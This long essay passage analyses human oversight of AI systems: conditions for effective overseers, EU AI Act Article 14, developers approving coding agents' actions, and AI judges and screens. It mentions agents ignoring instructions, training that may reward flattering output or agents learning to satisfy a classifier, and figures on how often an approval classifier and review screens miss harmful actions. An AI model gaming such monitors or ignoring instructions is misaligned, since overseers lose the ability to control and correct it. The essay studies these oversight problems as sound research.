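*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce a risk reliably. An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. She has self-control if she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while taking other people's interests into account.

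How far an overseer must meet each condition depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can ignore a recommendation and report the problem to the vendor. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because it affects how well an overseer meets the others. An experienced reviewer learns more from the same forty pages than a beginner does, so she has better epistemic access. A reviewer who loses her skill therefore also loses some control, even if her authority and the information she is shown don't change.

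On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. In Sterz and colleagues' example, a racist who oversees university admissions has the control he needs but uses it to mark down applicants of colour.

### How control can disappear while authority stays

Suppose the retailer's policy gives a human reviewer the final decision on every flagged refund. To speed up payments, the engineers let the agent pay as soon as the tool proposes approval. The reviewer can still click "reject", but the money has already gone, so her click only adds a note to the customer's account. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to influence the system. If she could stop a payment, but only by halting all refunds for the day, she would instead have an unattractive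 option. She would have causal power but good reason to use it rarely.

Now suppose that payments wait for the reviewer, but she sees only a summary. She can reject a payment, but she can't tell from the summary when she should. A summary can cover everything the agent did and still leave out what the agent received. If a customer asked for a refund on a kettle but attached a photograph of a toaster, a reviewer who reads only about the agent's polite and orderly reply can't know that the reply was wrong.

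The retailer could give the reviewer the full record and a working button and still undermine her self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. They treat this as a failure of the oversight, even if the person is conscientious. A reviewer who confirms nearly identical proposals all day is in a similar position.

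Her intentions can change too, without any ill will. Suppose her manager asks for a written justification of every rejection but not of approvals. Rejecting a doubtful refund now takes her an extra twenty minutes, which gives her a reason to approve it even though nobody has told her to let bad refunds through. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after overriding a system will sometimes leave a wrong output alone because they fear they couldn't explain the override. They also warn against giving one person two conflicting jobs, such as a recruiter who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfair selection. Faas and colleagues think the designers of an overseer's screen can't prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

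The AI tools caused only some of these losses. Engineers decided when the money would move, and a manager decided which clicks needed a justification. The retailer could reverse both decisions without changing the AI.

### Meaningful human control

Sterz and colleagues consider what a single overseer can do. Philosophers who study autonomous weapons have asked more broadly whether a whole system, including the people in it, is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

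A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would act differently if either were different. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it did so by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a selection tool might catch most bad refunds because dishonest customers have so far written long messages. It would be selecting by message length rather than dishonesty, and would fail once those customers wrote shorter messages.

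We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even if he was incapable of driving safely at the time, because his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea, which they call tracing, to systems that many people build and use. They require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

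This person can be a designer, a manager or even a legislator rather than the overseer, so the retailer's agent could be under meaningful human control while its reviewers have almost none. Some critics of autonomous weapons find this too permissive and insist that a human operator approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that control doesn't require a person close by in space or time, and that a person who is close by may have too little information to control anything. Distance still limits control in ways that matter for oversight. A head of operations who understands the agent perfectly can redesign it next month, but he can't stop a particular refund this afternoon unless somebody tells him about it.

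Their account is most useful for finding cases where understanding and responsibility fall to different people. In one of their cases, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that its commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. The retailer could have the same problem. The vendor's engineers may know that the selection tool misses new kinds of fraud, while the head of operations, who answers for the refunds, believes that it catches everything.

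Human control, on either account, does not guarantee a good result. If the retailer deliberately set its agent to refuse valid claims from customers who seemed unlikely to complain, the agent would track its managers' reasons, and the refusals would trace back to those managers. The agent would be under meaningful human control even as it cheated customers.

### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the nearest human. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can be blamed for a technical system's failure even when she had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

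One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. The managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

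Elish finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of this type on other aircraft, but many news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between autopilot and pilot, so when that interaction fails, the failure can officially be attributed only to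 the pilot.

She doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, and we can't tell from a few famous accidents how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had been working for months before the public heard about the accidents, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests that who gets blamed depends partly on what evidence is available when the public first hears about an accident.

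At the retailer, that evidence would probably be a log. If the agent pays out a large fraudulent claim, the log records that the reviewer clicked "approve" at 15:42. It doesn't record that the summary she was given left out the missing identity check, because nobody thought to log what summaries omit. An honest investigator could easily conclude that the tools worked and the reviewer failed. She would be partly responsible, though, if she had known for a month that the summaries omitted identity checks and had told nobody.

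Blaming people with little control may not make them feel responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those given one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If a retailer holds a reviewer accountable for decisions she can't influence, she may not feel that they are her own.

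### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring a human overseer can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised that a human must have discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people can't reliably meet them.

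Much of Green's evidence concerns people who were free to disagree with an algorithm. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges did override algorithms that predict a defendant's risk, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

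Green argues that if overseers can't catch a system's errors, requiring oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, if they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that if the scores aren't allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they are, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about their accuracy.

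Green also thinks oversight rules let the people who chose a system avoid responsibility for it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the chief of police all blamed the investigators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not decided to buy the system. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

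Green's argument is strongest against using an overseer to make up for a system that isn't good enough, but it is weaker against oversight in general because he defines human oversight as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues also count as overseers the developers who look for patterns across many cases and the compliance officers who can demand that a model be retrained. Green's evidence has little bearing on them, or on a reviewer who reads a random sample of last week's refunds and has the engineers switch the agent off.

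### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent that screened the retailer's job applicants probably would. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues analysed the text shortly before its final adoption and matched the list to their own conditions.

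| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
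| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Causal power and self-control |

Another article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act contains little about an overseer's intentions, although its penalties give companies a reason to care about the result. The list also covers the system's output but not its input, so it would not specifically require the retailer to show a reviewer the photograph of the toaster.

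These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Automation bias is the only psychological problem on the list, and Sterz and colleagues find its inclusion odd, since fatigue, low motivation and other biases also weaken oversight. Requiring only awareness of the bias is also a weak safeguard. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions, and Green cites research in which training did not eliminate the bias. A provider may therefore satisfy that item on the list by adding a warning to the screen, without making oversight effective, which the article separately requires.

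Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, this would let a company avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". To prevent this, European regulators say in their guidance that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the British regulator says that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

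It is hard to tell whether a reviewer is checking proposals carefully or approving them unread. When a tool is nearly always right, a careful reviewer agrees with it almost as often as one who reads nothing. Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign, but a reviewer who rejected more proposals just to look independent would make the decisions worse.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that a regulation can guarantee a person the authority to intervene, but not the ability to tell when she should. It proposes testing whether the person could still do the job without the AI. That test is too strict for results that are easier to check than to produce, such as a refund payment.

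### The case for keeping the rules

Even if many overseers are poor at spotting errors, the rules give providers duties that customers could not easily enforce on their own. A retailer that buys an agent with no usable log and no safe way to stop it can't add these features itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a moral obligation not to make it unduly difficult for users to check a system, and Article 14 makes a similar obligation legally binding.

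The rules also give the overseer the power to stop harm, even when someone else discovers it. If fifty rejected applicants call to say that the agent misread their qualifications, even an inattentive reviewer will know that something is wrong. If the reviewer had no stop button or no authority to use it, the rejections would continue while the retailer looked for someone who could end them.

Green could object that this comes too late for the first fifty applicants. He makes a similar complaint about rules that let people request a human review after a decision. He is right that a stop button does not justify introducing a bad system. But even a good system has risks that remain after technical precautions, and Gaube and colleagues regard oversight as a safeguard against those risks.

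Sterz and colleagues warn against both dismissing human oversight and writing it into law without a clear idea of what makes it effective. Much now depends on how courts and standards bodies interpret "effective" in Article 14. If they require evidence that overseers reduce harm, the Act will come close to part of what Green wants. His criticism will still apply in full if they require only that a named reviewer has a button to press.

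### Who decides what the overseer sees

An organiser can control a job by specifying its steps, but in AI oversight several people decide what reaches the overseer, and sometimes nobody does. At the retailer, the decisions might be divided as follows.

| Question | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| What does the agent record about its own work? | The agent's developer |
| Which records reach the reviewers? | The selection tool, within settings that the head of operations chose |
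| What does a one-page summary leave out? | The summarising tool, perhaps without anyone having specified it |
| How long may a reviewer spend on a case? | The head of operations |
| Does a rejection stop the payment? | The engineers who connected the tools to the payment system |

These decisions can help the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as one way to improve epistemic access. In their hiring example, a tool sets aside the applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly, so that the overseer has more time for the rest. But if the tool is wrong about what is obviously fair, she won't see the unfair assessments it sets aside, just as the retailer's reviewers never see the records their selection tool passes over.

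Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the overall results and can have the system redesigned. The retailer's reviewers do real-time oversight, so somebody else has to examine those records. If the head of operations has not assigned anyone that task, nobody oversees his own settings.

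The law may not close this gap. Article 14 places its design duties on the provider of the high-risk system. If the retailer buys its summarising tool from a different vendor, that vendor may have no duty under Article 14 to the people who rely on the tool, even though the tool determines most of what they see.

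## The developer who supervises coding agents

Many software developers now do work much like the refund reviewers'. A developer tells a coding agent what to build, the agent writes the code and runs commands on her computer, and she decides whether to accept the result. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers about this work and analysed records of what they approve, which makes software the best-documented case of people supervising AI agents. Like an organiser, the developer divides the work and says what each part must achieve. She also spends much of her day checking output she did not produce, and her employer may have chosen the agent and set her targets.

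### How developers supervise an agent

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits on it, for example by listing what it may never delete or writing a file of standing instructions. They then plan the task with the agent and split it into pieces small enough to test separately. While the agent works, they can watch its log and stop it. Afterwards they review what it produced.

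The participants rarely watched an agent while it ran, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. How closely they reviewed the result depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Setting limits and planning are an organiser's tasks, but some developers did little to set limits. One used the agent's default settings. Another got the agent through a different team, which had set it up and probably chosen the model too.

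For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents for about 40 minutes each and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. They compared the diagrams with an older account of supervision by Sheridan, who also helped to devise the four stages of automation. Sheridan's supervisor, who might oversee an autopilot or an industrial robot, makes a plan and then translates it into commands. A coding agent can act directly on the plan, so planning and instructing become one step. The developers also distinguished monitoring the agent from waiting for it. While waiting, they planned another task or, in one case, watched YouTube. Sheridan's supervisor learns from experience, and some of these developers also wrote what they had learned into files for the agent to read next time.

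Park and colleagues then used the same scheme to analyse 102 Reddit discussion threads. Developers there described putting more effort into the plan so that less would need correcting, handing part of the supervision to other agents, and reusing written guidance. One had Claude draft a plan and Codex criticise it until the two agreed. Some claimed that a good plan let agents run for days without interruption, but nobody checked this. Park and colleagues chose the threads in which a model had tagged the most passages about supervision, so people with elaborate methods are probably over-represented.

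### Substitutes for reading the code

Reviewing an agent's code is slow because the developer did not write it. One of Dhanorkar's participants wanted to change just a font size and had to spend quite a while trying to understand the code first. If the developer finds a fault and has the agent fix it, she may have to review everything again, since the agent may have changed other parts.

The developers had found four ways to save effort. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. But participants also complained that agents sometimes ignore instructions, which rereading the plan would not reveal. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd.

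Many participants relied on tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. Relying on tests is more defensible because a result can be easier to check than to produce, but several participants said it works only if the tests are good. Agents often write the tests too, and even a person who writes them can cover only the failures she has thought of.

The riskiest shortcut was trusting the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit" to him, but reading every line is a weak check if the reviewer can't recognize a mistake.

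By contrast, the 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil whom Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* said they used AI mainly for work they knew how to check. Bastos and Ribeiro also see a "formative paradox" in these accounts: learning with AI tends to be shallow, which makes it harder to acquire the critical judgement that employers increasingly want. The interviews can't show whether these newcomers had learned less than they would have without AI. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is better evidence on that question because it had a comparison group without AI.

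Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much to read. They may be right, but the interviews show only that developers use the shortcuts, not how many errors get through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company as the interviewers, and nearly all used agents several times a week or more. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after a task, which partly explains the categories the answers fell into.

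### Approving what the agent does

An agent can delete a file or send data to a website without leaving any trace in the code it hands over. A developer therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Just over half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

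Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

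These answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it may also be sensible. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allowlists, which let developers approve some commands in advance, so two people who gave the same answer may have been facing very different requests.

Usage records don't depend on what developers remember. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises a February 2026 report by Anthropic, newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

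These figures are encouraging, but they have other explanations. A user who approves everything automatically gets no requests to refuse, so she can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she watched no more closely than before. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, adds that the product required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves.

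A higher rate of interruption doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions, because developers may interrupt mostly to get the right program written. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic has since handed most of these approvals to a classifier by default, in a setting called auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Many users had already stopped deciding case by case. At some point, 62% had switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control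 a computer directly.

Paid testers in the company's experiment also became less attentive within a single session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout. But when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

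With auto mode, the developer gives up routine approval decisions, which people often make badly. Anthropic decides what the classifier blocks by default, and her company's administrators can add prohibitions, fix the setting for everyone or turn the feature off. She can still switch modes if they allow it. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers use. As Bainbridge would have recognised, a developer who no longer handles routine approvals will have had less practice when a serious one arrives.

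### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Developers also review one another's code before it becomes part of a shared program, and agents have increased this work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests each month as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

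The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

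These percentages alone don't show the full change, because the total grew so much. The table applies them to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end, assuming that the shares and the total are measured from about the same date.

| What human reviewers did | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Left at least one written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
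| Did not review it | 11 | about 100 |

People therefore did more substantive reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that no person looked at grew about ninefold. In Wu's survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that is becoming hard to maintain. They also wouldn't show whether developers have stopped learning how their colleagues' code works, which they do partly by reviewing it.

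The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on spending, and developers were not randomly assigned to use agents. Output rose mainly after each developer began using AI and as she used it more, so the officer's target did not directly cause most of the increase. But the officer had chosen to count completed pull requests, and that number could double without anyone noticing that people were reviewing a smaller share of them.

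### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak oversight can make itself worse. People who rely on agents get less practice and pay less attention, so they approve more readily. If the companies that build agents then treat approval as a sign of good work, training will favour whatever people approve most easily, such as confident summaries and plans that are quick to skim. Such output makes careful judgement even less likely. A company can cause this unintentionally by training for approval when it wants correct actions that someone has examined.

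They call this a potential feedback loop, and the evidence is much better for some parts of it than for others.

| Link in the loop | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Using agents weakens the skill and attention that oversight needs | Short experiments on learners, mixed results from medicine, and testers who became less attentive within a session | Partly evidenced, but nobody has followed developers' oversight skill over years |
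| Overseers approve work without examining it closely | Interviews, Wu's survey and Anthropic's experiment | Well evidenced, though not that it gets worse over months |
| Companies treat approvals as a sign of success | They commonly train models on human ratings and track user disapproval | Plausible for agents, but not shown for permission clicks |
| Training then favours output that people don't scrutinise | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them | Conjectured by analogy |
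| That output weakens judgement further | Fluent answers and citations can mislead people about accuracy | Conjectured as a lasting effect |

The interviews are not fully independent support for the argument, because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is also broader than the evidence. Much of the research behind it concerns people who let AI do a task for them, not developers who read an agent's code, question it and fix some of it themselves. Some of the Reddit users in Park's sample read the code to keep understanding the system they were building. Careful oversight like this might preserve skills that developers would lose by checking the code carelessly, but nobody has tested whether it does.

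Recent changes in AI development may also weaken the loop. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and they worry that human feedback will no longer reliably correct the models. This shift also reduces the influence of careless human approvals on training. When a classifier approves an action, there is no human approval to learn from, although an agent might learn to satisfy the classifier instead.

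Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but the evidence of harm in this reply consists of self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows much about whether developers will adapt. If experienced users really are interrupting agents at the right moments instead of approving their actions, some adaptation has already begun.

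Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can be wrong, can make people trust an agent too much, and helps only a reader who still examines it critically. Wu's result on diffs suggests that what a tool displays may matter. A diff shows what the agent changed, whereas an explanation is the agent's own account of the change. Neither would help a developer who is tired after six hours of approving requests, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues think managers have to address.

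Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated AI systems that reliably do what people want, and that training on human preferences may not produce them if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is their reply to the objection that such systems wouldn't need human oversight, and it is a good reason not to abandon oversight before such systems exist. It doesn't show that people must keep checking every kind of action as closely as they do now, and the classifier's results suggest that routine commands need less checking.

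### Organiser, worker or checker

Braverman described managers who took the planning of work away from the people who carried it out. The developer seems to be in the opposite position, because she keeps the planning and hands the execution to a machine. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives figures for this division of work from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each session, listed the important decisions and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

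Developers also seem to review plans more carefully than permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans probably contain more to object to than routine commands do, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people use their judgement mainly on the plan.

For a single task, the developer organises the agent's work, which reverses the pattern Braverman described, but only partly, because execution also involves design. Anthropic's model classified the choice of programming language as an execution decision, although that choice can shape a project for years. One of Dhanorkar's participants complained that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. A developer who doesn't read the code may not know that the agent has made such a decision.

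Planning also depends on knowledge that people have usually gained by doing the work. Anthropic used a model to rate how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other. Understanding the subject also seemed to matter more than being a programmer, since people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often in sessions that produced code. But a lawyer whose program passes its tests may still be unable to tell whether it is secure. Some developers deliberately protect their knowledge. In Wu's survey, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

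Within the company, the developer is still a worker. The chief technology officer in He's study set a target for every engineer, and administrators can decide whether an agent's actions need her approval. When a colleague sends her a large change written by an agent, she is a checker with little say over how much she has to review. The same person can have all three roles on the same day.

The instruction files that developers write for their agents could shift the balance further. Taylor's managers turned what machinists knew into rules that others could follow, and developers who write these files do the same with their own knowledge. A developer who keeps and revises her own file gets a better agent and loses nothing. But a product manager in Park's study said that such material also accumulates at the company level. An employer could give the collected files to cheaper staff or to unsupervised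 agents, and the developers who wrote them would then have no say in how the work is done.

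## AI systems that evaluate other AI systems

AI laboratories have turned judgement into written rules, as developers do when they write instruction files for their coding agents. The laboratories wrote down what makes a chatbot's answer good or harmful, hired people to apply the rules, and then had models apply them. They have since begun to hand parts of safety research to models as well.

### Raters and their guidelines

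Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the one marked better. Somebody has to decide what "better" means and how much of that decision to leave to the rater.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe two approaches to labelling data. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.) In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, which helps researchers learn what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, all raters apply a single view set out in written guidelines. Someone other than the worker sets the standard, as in Franklin's prescriptive technology. A company that wants a model to follow its content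 policy needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets fit neither approach because their creators never decided how to handle raters' opinions.

They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three equal groups and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table's last column gives agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

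| What the raters received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no detectable difference, and people who received it seem to have relied on their own views instead. Twenty people given detailed guidelines judged almost alike. Their agreement doesn't show that they judged well, since people can agree closely on how to apply a bad rule.

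Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines at least let outsiders see the rule and dispute it. Disagreement between raters also becomes informative, because it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. But according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item, so it can be hard to tell later which problem caused a strange label.

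### What raters can object to

Workers who apply a bad rule all day are the most likely to notice the problem, but they may have no way to change the rule. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes this as the normal situation for workers at three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. The study analysed 210 instruction documents and included 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. Most of the workers' tasks involved labelling images, social media posts and search results for machine learning.

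The platforms' instructions often warned that workers who gave inaccurate answers would lose their pay and their access to the job. An answer counted as accurate if it matched what the client expected. A Venezuelan worker who labelled hateful posts said that the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would. In another task, Miceli and Posada saw an image that they considered clearly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to treat such content as racist. Platform workers could not send comments to the client. They also had good reason not to object, since they earned about $20 a week on average and some had no other income.

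Workers at the Argentine company had somewhat more say. They could ask their team leaders questions, and the company's largest client drafted its instructions with the managers. One client let them invent their own labels for vehicles in a video. But managers encouraged them to think about what the client would want.

Miceli and Posada chose to study places where people badly needed the work, so their findings may not apply to a doctor or lawyer whom a laboratory pays well to rate a chatbot's answers. The case still shows that making a rule visible is of limited use if the people who see its faults cannot reach anyone who could correct it.

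### Models as raters

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model does part of the work of human raters. The developers write a list of principles, and the model chooses which of two answers better fits a principle. The developers then use its choices to train a chatbot. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, while the model judged which were less harmful.

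AI judges have since become common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how developers use a judge's preferences as a training signal and often keep an example only if enough judges agree on it.

This arrangement lets developers revise a principle in an afternoon without retraining hundreds of raters, and nobody has to guess what the client wants in order to get paid. People still write the standard. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" is no more detailed than the short definition in Röttger's experiment, and people who had only that definition relied on their own views. A model has to fill in the missing detail with whatever it learned in training, which its developers can examine only in part.

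Developers may also lose a way to notice ambiguous rules. If twenty people apply an ambiguous rule, they will probably disagree about what it means, which shows the author that it needs rewriting. Twenty copies of one model are likely to read the rule in much the same way, so it may seem clear.

### What an AI screen lets through

AI evaluators also determine which cases people see. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 records of its agents' work, and 20 of them contain serious misbehaviour. An AI screen flags 100 records, including 16 of the 20 bad ones. Even if reviewers judge all 100 correctly, they miss the other four because they never see them. The screen's designer has therefore limited reviewers to finding at most 80% of the bad records.

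As with the retailer's selection tool, the reviewers still find far more bad records than they would by reading at random. But the screen limits how much better reviewing can help. If reviewers recognise 90% of the bad records they see, they find 14.4 on average, and training them to recognise every one would add only 1.6. A screen that flagged all 20 bad records would add 3.6 without any improvement in the reviewers.

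The designer could set the screen to flag more records, say 400, including 19 of the bad ones. The reviewers would then have a quarter of the time for each record, and might miss more bad ones than the three extra that the screen flagged. Either way, the designer makes the choice, perhaps without knowing how long a reviewer needs for each record.

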